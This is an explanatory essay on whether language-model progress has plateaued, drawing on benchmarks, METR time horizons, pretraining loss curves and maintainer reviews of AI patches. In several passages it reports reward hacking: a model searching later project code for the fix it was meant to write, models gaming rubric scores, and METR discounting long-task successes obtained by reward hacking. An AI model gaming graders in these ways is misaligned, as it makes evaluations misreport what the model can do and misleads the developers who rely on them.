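Skills can also stay weak within a field that developers train heavily. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a programming task may pass the automatic tests, though some are better designed than others. If the grader checks only the tests, all of these solutions get the same score, so training doesn't favour good design. A model could become excellent at passing tests while its designs improved only incidentally.

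Training with a bad grader may be worse than training with none, because models sometimes get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might look through later versions of a project's code for the fix it was supposed to write. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named reward hacking as a top concern, and one founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of checking. A grader for judgement would be even harder to make robust. If it gave high scores to persuasive research plans, it could teach a model to be persuasive without teaching it which plans would work.

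### Grading work that has no single right answer

Developers can use rubrics instead of relying on exact answers or human experts. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model can check an answer against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how to use rubrics in reinforcement learning, with criteria that can differ for each question and have different weights.

Suppose a rubric for a medical answer gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for telling the patient when to seek urgent care, and 2 for plain language. An answer that names the cause in plain language but omits the advice on urgent care gets 7 of 10 points, or a reward of 0.7. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is a rubric with one criterion.

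This lets developers train on many more kinds of work. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), researchers had a model grade its own answers against rubrics, which reduced the resources needed for training and improved the model's performance on hard tasks. They tested the method only on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, so it may not work as well elsewhere. Medicine also suits this method because doctors already agree on much of what a good answer should contain.

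Rubrics can also help on tasks with exact answers, because a grader can't judge whether the reasoning was sound from the final answer alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, describes rubrics that penalize false steps in mathematical reasoning even when the final answer is right. It also reports an experiment in which combining exact checks with rubric scores worked better than using either alone.

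But rubric scores can stop being informative, as benchmark scores do when they saturate. If all eight of a model's answers meet every criterion, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, even if an expert would find one far better than the rest. *Open Rubric System* (2026) identifies this limited ability to distinguish answers as a weakness of scoring each answer separately, and warns that models can game such scores until training breaks down. It instead uses a grader that compares answers in pairs, with criteria adapted to each pair.

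Comparing answers in pairs helps because people can often tell which of two pieces of work is better without being able to explain why. It doesn't help when the grader can't tell which is better. Choosing between two research plans, for example, takes much of the judgement that the developer wants the model to learn. Rubrics have a similar limit, because someone who can't say what good taste is will struggle to write a rubric for it. Rubrics therefore let developers train some skills they would otherwise neglect for lack of a grader, but taste and initiative will probably be the last skills they cover.

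### One weak skill can hold down a whole task

Most jobs need several skills at once, so one neglected skill can matter far more than its share of the work suggests. Suppose a task needs six skills, and a model has a 95% chance of getting through the part that depends on each of the first five but only a 30% chance with the sixth. If failures are independent, so that failing in one part doesn't make failure in another more or less likely, then

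success = 0.95^5 × 0.30 = 23%

Now suppose the developer raises the five strong skills to 99%. This eliminates four-fifths of the failures in those skills, and benchmarks for them would look almost solved, but success on the whole task rises only to 29%. Raising the weak skill to 60% instead would increase success on the whole task to 46%. If the developer never improves the weak skill, whole-task success can't exceed 30%, and a chart of it would flatten just below that level.

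Failures may not be independent in practice. A confusing request might cause trouble with every skill at once, in which case the failures overlap. Or each skill might fail on different requests. The table gives the results in the two extreme cases as well:

| Change | Independent failures | Failures overlap as much as possible | Failures never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 30% | 5% |
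| Five strong skills raised to 99% | 29% | 30% | 25% |
| Weak skill raised to 60% | 46% | 60% | 35% |

The starting point varies a lot, but raising the weak skill helps more in every case. The example assumes that the model can't work around its weakness, for instance by using a tool or asking someone.

If a supervisor supplies the missing skill by always handling the sixth part correctly, success rises from 23% to 77%. A model can therefore be very useful under supervision and still be unable to do the job alone, as the participant in the 2025 discussion had experienced.

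By the same arithmetic, developers may be able to improve a weak skill without first identifying it, if they train on the whole task and can grade the final result. Most of the failures will come from the weak skill. Raising its success rate by one percentage point adds about 0.77 points to success on the whole task, compared with 0.24 for one of the strong skills. Training is therefore likely to favour attempts in which the weak skill worked.

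Training on whole tasks has two problems. Dubois notes that a score at the end of a long attempt contains little information about which step made the difference, so learning is slow. And if the model succeeded at the weak skill only 1% of the time, it would complete the whole task less than 1% of the time, and most sets of attempts would contain no success to learn from. Still, Barber and Denain found growing interest in long tasks that agents complete from start to finish. These tasks should expose more weak skills than isolated exercises do.

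*Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how 17 models from around 2024 performed on tasks that needed two skills at once. It tested seven single skills, including reasoning, coding, image recognition and Spanish, and seven pairs of them, with 100 prompts for each skill and each pair. Experts rated sample answers from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings, and GPT-4o used these as references to grade the 17 models. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 1 to 100.

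In 58 cases, a model's scores on the two single skills differed by more than 3 points. The combined score was lower than both single scores in 38 of these cases. In the other 20, it fell between the two but closer to the lower one.

Part of this could be because the combined prompts were harder. The average score was 65.7 for single skills and 58.7 for combined ones, and a general drop of that size would push many combined scores below both single scores even if the weaker skill had no special effect. Zhong and colleagues tried to prevent this by using the same proportions of easy, medium and hard prompts throughout, but difficulty is hard to match across different kinds of task.

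They also changed one skill at a time by giving two models new instructions, without retraining them. Claude 3 Haiku was weaker at images than at reasoning. One set of instructions raised its image score by 3.7 points and lowered its reasoning score by 1.4, and its score on tasks that needed both skills rose by 4.6. Another set raised its reasoning score by 2.9 points and lowered its image score by 1.0, and its score on the tasks that needed both fell by 3.5.

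Gemini 1.5 Flash fit the pattern less well. It was also weaker at images. Instructions raised its image score by 6.2 points and lowered its reasoning score by 3.3, but its combined score hardly changed. Across both models, one skill improved while the other got worse in 10 cases, and in nine of them the combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker skill.

These changes are small for a test with 100 prompts. One step on the experts' scale equals about 25 points, so if individual ratings typically vary by one step, each average has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The study is reasonable evidence that a weak skill mattered more than a strong one in these models, but it doesn't show that the weakest skill alone determined the result.

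### Telling neglect from a true limit

Dubois thinks the weaknesses of OpenAI's models in fields such as law and medicine come from neglect rather than a true limit, and that more training would fix them. He sees no reason why the methods that work for programming and mathematics wouldn't work in other fields.

He says programming has two advantages. The people who build the models use them to write code every day, so they notice what is wrong, but few of them could tell a good legal argument from a mediocre one. Results are also often easy to check. In cybersecurity, for example, he says models improved quickly because a developer can immediately test whether a security hole a model found is real.

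Practical programming may be a skill that stayed weak until models were trained on it. According to Dubois, OpenAI's first reasoning models trained mainly on problems with known answers, such as coding contests. OpenAI then adapted the same methods to messier everyday work, and around December 2025 he felt the models had become reliable enough to do a significant part of the company's own work. However, OpenAI was changing other things at the same time, and Dubois has an obvious interest in the view that his team can fix the remaining weaknesses.

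Dubois also describes a weakness that is much harder to classify. A model may start out more useful than most new employees, but they become more useful every month as they learn how the company works, while the model stays at about the same level because it doesn't learn from its time there. When ChatGPT came out, Dubois and his friends considered founding a start-up to work on this, and they expected OpenAI to solve it quickly. More than three years later, nobody had. He believes enough resources would solve it but says he doesn't know why it is taking so long. Someone who believes in a true limit could cite the same history as evidence.

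The two explanations also overlap when a skill is extremely hard to grade. If judging a decision meant waiting ten years, training a model on thousands of such decisions would be impractical, and the skill would be at a true limit for the time being. An easier way to grade would remove that limit without any change to the model's design. It would not help a model that needed millions of examples of every new kind of problem, as Ruthenis suspects current models do. Training a weak skill on purpose is the most direct way to find out which is the case.

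### Whether general training reaches these skills anyway

The main objection is that developers don't have to target a skill to improve it. Pretraining data covers an enormous range of human activity, including people's arguments, decisions and criticisms of one another's work. Sutskever describes it as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". A model that gets better at predicting this text should pick up some judgement, whether or not anyone tests for it.

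Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, made a similar case for reinforcement learning in the 2026 interview *Ryan Greenblatt*. He expects that training models on small AI research tasks with checkable results will also make them better at the rest of AI research. In his experience, current models don't resemble savants with a single narrow talent. He says they can already match mediocre researchers fairly well, and that their taste and intuition are improving.

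Epoch AI's finding that models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once seems to support him, but it covers only skills that somebody has managed to measure. It may mean that all skills are improving, or only that the measurable ones are. Greenblatt's impression is more relevant because it covers taste, which benchmarks mostly leave out. It is still an impression, like the opposite one from 2025, and both may have been accurate for the models of their time.

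The weak-skill explanation can also hold when neglected skills improve. Suppose that general training raises the weak skill in the six-skill example from 30% to 35% while hillclimbing raises the other five to 99%. Every skill has improved, but success on the whole task rises only from 23% to 33%. It would have reached 57% if the weak skill had risen to 60%. The objection succeeds only if untargeted skills improve fast enough to matter, which depends on how broadly training transfers.

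Sutskever doubts that models' skill is broad, and he explains why by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because doing well with so little practice suggests more general talent. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, since developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more. The analogy explains how a model could have excellent contest results and poor judgement, but it isn't evidence about how much judgement any particular model has.

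Patel pressed Greenblatt on the same point, arguing that models had produced impressive specific results in mathematics, such as counterexamples to conjectures, but nothing like the invention of a new field. AI research also needs new ways of thinking. Patel's example was scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Discovering them took careful thought about which experiments to run, and checking whether a model had that ability would take much longer than checking whether it had made a training run faster.

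Greenblatt replied that the difference is one of degree. Models already find small new ideas in mathematics, and founding a field is among its greatest achievements. He also thinks that AI research depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does, and more on good intuition about the details of experiments. He accepts that models still lack much of that intuition. If he is right, developers can partly train the skill that holds models back, because many small experiments give a clear result within hours.

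The participant in the 2025 discussion expected developers to keep neglecting what they couldn't measure until about 2027 or 2028, when it would be clear that larger models and more hillclimbing weren't enough. Developers seem to have started working on these neglected skills sooner. By early 2026 they were buying office tasks and looking for ways to train models on longer conversations with users, and researchers were writing rubrics for open-ended questions. Plateaus caused by neglect may end earlier than the participant expected, at least for skills that someone can find a way to grade.

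## Has overall capability flattened?

If language models in general had reached a true limit, broad measures of their ability should have stopped improving. If benchmark scores flattened because of neglected skills or unrepresentative tests instead, models could still be improving at most of what anyone measures. Three broad measures go back far enough to check: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and pretraining loss. The index and the time horizons have kept rising. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed for almost three years, then fell steeply in 2026. The flat period had been the best evidence sceptics had for a general limit.

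### The capabilities index

Epoch AI fits two straight lines to the models that set a new record on its index when they came out. Models without step-by-step reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, gained 6 points a year. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, gained 14. These are some of the records:

| Model | Release | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
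| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Epoch AI's *Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 and the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, a score of 169. Extending the trend line for reasoning models to that month gives about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of the expected range.

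Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and comparing how well each curve predicted data not used in the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models.

Even so, the best score rose by less than one point from late April to the end of August 2026, although Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) in that time. GPT-6 Astra ended the stall within the following weeks, though on 1 September it would have been fair to call it a plateau in general capability. At 14 points a year, four months of normal progress adds about five points, and each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction. A four-month stall is therefore weak evidence that capability has flattened.

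Like any combined score, the index could also keep rising while skills that nobody tests stood still.

### Time horizons

METR estimates time horizons by fitting a curve to each model's success rate on software tasks of very different lengths. Lee lists the horizons at 50% success as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months.

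The latest of these figures is very uncertain, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR's interval for the task length at which Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time runs from 5 to 66 hours. If a model fails nearly every task longer than four hours, that length must be below four hours. But Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so there were too few failures to show where its success rate drops.

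The uncertainty in Opus 4.6's time horizon matters more when comparing it with recent models than with GPT-4. Even at 5 hours, the bottom of the interval, its horizon would be 75 times GPT-4's, a doubling every 5.6 months. But the estimate for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, was about 6 hours. The time horizons therefore rule out a plateau since 2023, but they don't show whether Opus 4.6 was better than GPT-5.2, which was two months older. Until METR writes more hard tasks, the shortage of them could make a real plateau look like progress, or real progress look like a plateau.

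Corrections and cheating also make it harder to tell whether capability has flattened. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours and later corrected it to 12. METR also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate because of reward hacking. Excluding those would lower a measured success rate of 50% on such tasks to at most 42%.

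In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus objected that 50% success is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Horizons are much shorter at a stricter bar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that in December 2025 Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but managed only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. Anyone who needed reliable work on half-hour tasks would have seen a plateau.

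That had changed by METR's report of May 2026, when the best public horizon at 80% success was about an hour and a half, with an interval from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so requiring 80% success lowers the curve but doesn't flatten it. Marcus is right that nobody has comparable data for 95% or 99%, the success rates many businesses would want. The objection that the data covers only software is harder to answer, because the weak-skill explanation also predicts fast progress in software.

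### How pretraining seemed to stall

For years, each major version of GPT was trained with roughly a hundred times as much computation as the last. In late 2024, several news reports suggested that this approach had stopped working. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collects them. Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the company's expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, beat earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.

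SemiAnalysis gave a different account of why Anthropic had not released Claude 3.5 Opus. It wrote that Anthropic had finished training the model, that it performed as well as expected for its size, and that Anthropic used it to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's prices make this plausible. It charged $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic could move most of a large model's ability into a small one, it had little reason to sell the large one.

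OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a lukewarm reception. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model, which he calls a big disaster from OpenAI's point of view. GPT-5 followed that summer and was the first main GPT version to use less pretraining computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

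OpenAI had a practical reason not to scale up GPT-5's training as far as the old trend implied. Continuing the trend would have required about 10^27 operations. By one estimate, such a run would have taken at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total and also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Researchers had also found ways to get more performance from the same computing power. Transformer concluded that pretraining had paused and would resume when the data centres were ready. Outsiders could not tell in 2025 whether that was right, because no developer had published its loss figures.

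### What OpenAI's loss figures show

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published log-perplexity figures. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, these scores mean that the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37% (e^−0.99) and 40% (e^−0.91), respectively.

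Improvement then almost stopped, and Zvi observes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in early 2026, and the loss soon fell below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's released models. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

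Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems, which OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the right token only from 40% to 47%, but these differences multiply over a text. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the actual text about three million times (e^15) the probability that a model at 0.91 does.

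It is harder to say that the lower loss caused the mathematical advances. Zvi points out that many things about OpenAI's models were improving at the same time, and Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki still ventures that further transformative abilities will appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. At the 2026 rate of progress, a model at 0.76 would reach that range in five or six months.

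### Why GPT-4o and o3 differ

During the years when loss stood still, capability did not. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are 27 points apart on Epoch AI's index, with nearly equal loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to OpenAI on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and set loss beside Anthropic's version of the capability index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

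| Model | Release | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but their capability scores were 130, 133 and 140.

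The explanation is that loss describes the base model, before post-training. A base model imitates the hasty guesses and wrong answers in its data as well as the careful solutions. Suppose it solves a problem in 5% of attempts, when it happens to work through the steps. Reinforcement learning can make it work through the steps more often and raise that to 60%, and the model can also generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Neither changes how well the base model predicts the next token, which is what loss measures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise credits reinforcement learning with much of o3's gain.

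The table also shows why GPT-4.5 disappointed. The big run lowered the loss, and the model scored 10 points above GPT-4o. But o1 had gained 15.5 points two months earlier without lowering the loss. A company choosing how to use its next chips would have picked reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's later base models went back to roughly GPT-4's level. According to Zvi, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

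This is strong evidence against a true limit on pretraining in those years. In February 2025 OpenAI had a base model that predicted code better than the ones it built on for the rest of the year. The curve was flat because, by then, better base models gave less improvement for their cost than post-training did.

### What ended the slowdown

OpenAI attributes the steep fall of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. It attributes a smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. This fits Transformer's prediction that pretraining would resume when the data centres were ready, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

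Anthropic's experience suggests that methods mattered a great deal. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations each, and many used far less. That is under a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed to stay on the old trend. Anthropic's curve also includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model has a sharply lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2.

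### How far to trust a loss curve

Pachocki concedes several weaknesses in the measure, including that the lowest achievable loss is unknown. No model can predict code perfectly, because programmers make arbitrary choices. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's dataset would have removed about half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only about a quarter if it were 0.30. Loss must flatten as models approach the floor, and Pachocki expects smaller reductions there to bring larger leaps in intelligence. A future plateau in loss could therefore mean that models have no more to learn from the data, even though they are still getting smarter.

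Another weakness is that the number depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose one model reads a file as 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 per token, and another reads it as 225 longer tokens with an average loss of 1.00. Both have a total loss of 225, so they predict the file equally well, but the second looks worse. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Zvi mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this, in which case part of the flat stretch could hide real improvement. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens would avoid the problem.

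Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, is concerned that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts it but thinks it possible, noting that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. A test made of OpenAI's own code could also favour newer models if they had trained on more code in the same style. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same dataset with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol and far below GPT-4's 0.91. This makes it less likely that the fall comes from something peculiar to OpenAI's training data, but it doesn't confirm the sharp bend in early 2026.

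Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models better. Such a cap would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also expects that developers would find ways to manipulate the number once it constrained them, and would rely more on reinforcement learning, where a faulty reward can teach a model to chase scores. He would rather combine several measures, including capability indices that measure the finished model. Combining measures also makes sense for forecasting, because from 2023 to 2025 loss alone would have suggested that AI had nearly stopped improving.

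### Faster at Anthropic, steady at Google

Anthropic let METR investigate internally whether its pace of progress had changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

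Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

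In the main measurement, METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted by Zvi. Unreleased models affect this result, and Zvi thinks someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the pace was unchanged apart from one jump at Claude Mythos.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, though even 1.1 would mean that progress had not slowed. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. The choice of benchmarks may also matter. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index leans more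 towards programming and agent tasks, and less towards mathematics, than Epoch AI's does.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is compatible with a doubling of the rate of progress, because if AI made half of the work 12 times faster and did not speed up the other half, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. Self-reports from informal polls are also weak evidence.

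METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within 12 months. This is relevant to the fear that developers will soon run out of text to train on. However, METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its final view.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

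By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

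Both reports could be accurate, since they describe different companies and use different indices. Google's account also changed quickly. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Whether progress is accelerating remains open, but neither a steady rise at Google nor a doubled rate at Anthropic is a plateau.

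### Scoring "A Bear Case"

In March 2025, shortly after GPT-4.5 came out, Ruthenis predicted in *A Bear Case* that GPT-5 would be even less of an improvement on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had been on GPT-4. The pattern would continue with GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, which Ruthenis imagined as vastly larger models that OpenAI might train by 2029. They would bring minor conveniences and benchmark gains that meant little. Epoch AI's index allows a rough check:

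| Step | Gain in points | Time between releases | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 11.4 | 23 months | 6 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 12.4 | 5 months | 28 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 8.7 | 8 months | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra | about 10 | about 5 months | about 25 |

On this measure, the forecast for GPT-5 was wrong, but not by much if we consider only the size of the step. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points, so the first two steps could easily be equal, or the one that looks smaller could be the larger. The step to GPT-5.5 was smaller than the one before it, as Ruthenis expected, and the step to GPT-6 Astra was probably a little larger again. The forecast was badly wrong about the speed of progress.

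Judging by version numbers also makes GPT-5 look like a bigger advance than it was. OpenAI had released o3 four months earlier with a score of 147.1, so GPT-5's 150 was only 2.9 points better than what its users already had. People had reason to find GPT-5 underwhelming in August 2025, and may have taken it as confirmation of *A Bear Case*.

Ruthenis's forecast about pretraining loss held up for a year. OpenAI built nothing in 2025 that clearly improved on GPT-4.5's base model, and GPT-5 was not the much larger model the forecast assumed, so it didn't test what such a model could do. The 2026 models are a better test, and they count against the essay. Falling loss alone would not persuade Ruthenis, who accepts that scaling lowers loss but denies that this amounts to general intelligence. New results on open mathematics problems are stronger evidence against the essay because they can't be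 dismissed as benchmark gains.

### Limits that an average can miss

The essay's broader claim, that progress would continue without reaching the abilities that matter most, is much harder to test with these measures. Suppose a tenth of the index's weight measured skills that had stopped improving, while everything else gained 14 points a year. The index would still gain about 12.6 points a year. That 1.4-point shortfall is smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, so the stalled skills would not show up in the total for at least a couple of years.

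Two cases may involve such skills. McCandlish summarizes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, even at a company where it may have doubled the pace of progress. Google's engineers were still involved in most code changes. Developers may have neglected the missing ability in these cases, or current language models may be unable to acquire it. If no benchmark requires that ability, a true limit on it would not lower the index.

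## A disputed case: AI code that maintainers would merge

Writing code that other programmers are willing to maintain may be a skill that can stall without much effect on an average benchmark score. Most programming benchmarks count a task as solved once the code passes automated tests. The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, which compares the two standards for five models released between June 2024 and September 2025. About a week later, the Entropic Thoughts post *Are LLMs not getting better?* used METR's results to argue that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

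### A first comparison on 18 tasks

METR had already found a gap between tests and human judgement in August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Human maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The model's code passed all the human author's tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its patches (sets of edits to the code) by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

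Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, and none of the four was good enough to merge. Even if half of all test-passing patches were good enough, a sample of four would contain no good ones about 6% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that such patches are rarely mergeable. The faults were more informative. All four patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke formatting or similar rules. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of them mergeable.

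Each fault might be easy to fix if somebody pointed it out. But all 15 patches had at least three of the five kinds of fault METR looked for, and a patch can't have any of them if it is to be merged. METR also used a basic agent and spent little time improving its prompts.

### What the maintainers reviewed

For the March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and decided whether to merge each one or request changes. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI, though they may sometimes have guessed.

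METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models, since every test-passing patch in the earlier comparison would have failed for missing tests alone. The tasks were also much smaller. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, versus more than 500 in the earlier comparison.

METR counted any patch that failed the automatic tests as rejected. To check whether this was fair, it had the maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid code. OpenAI found faulty tests far more often in its audit, but it examined only tasks that o3 had trouble solving.

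The table shows how many patches passed the automatic tests. It also gives METR's estimate of each model's 50% time horizon, based first on the tests and then on the maintainers' approval.

| Model | Release | Passed tests, of 95 | Horizon by tests | Horizon by approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
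| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

METR is confident that time horizons are much shorter when measured by maintainer approval than by the tests, but not that they grow more slowly. Few SWE-bench Verified tasks are very short or very long, so METR had to extend the fitted curves well beyond the data.

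### Adjusting for strict reviewers

Reviewers sometimes reject good work. To measure how often, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval gets a normalised score of 50%. The automatic scores need no adjustment because every human patch passed the tests.

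Before this adjustment, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks, and maintainers approved their patches on about 21%. Maintainers thus approved about 38% of the AI patches that passed the tests, a little over half the rate for human patches. After the adjustment, approval averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7).

The 68% comes from only 47 human-written patches, so its standard error is nearly 7 points and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The gap would shrink to about 18 points at 55% and grow to about 30 at 81%, so it is real, but its size is uncertain.

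The growth rates are harder to interpret. Approval gained 9.6 points a year less than the automatic score, but the standard error is 5.5, so the difference could be chance. Without the adjustment, the difference is 15.5 points, but most of that is a side effect of strict reviewing. A straight line through the five automatic scores rises by about 28 points a year. If maintainers rejected 32% of good patches at random, approval would rise at only 68% of that rate, or about 19 points a year. That 9-point gap would appear even if the models' code improved as fast as their test scores.

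METR also tried a lower bar, counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that the gap comes only from fussy objections to nearly finished work.

### Why maintainers rejected patches
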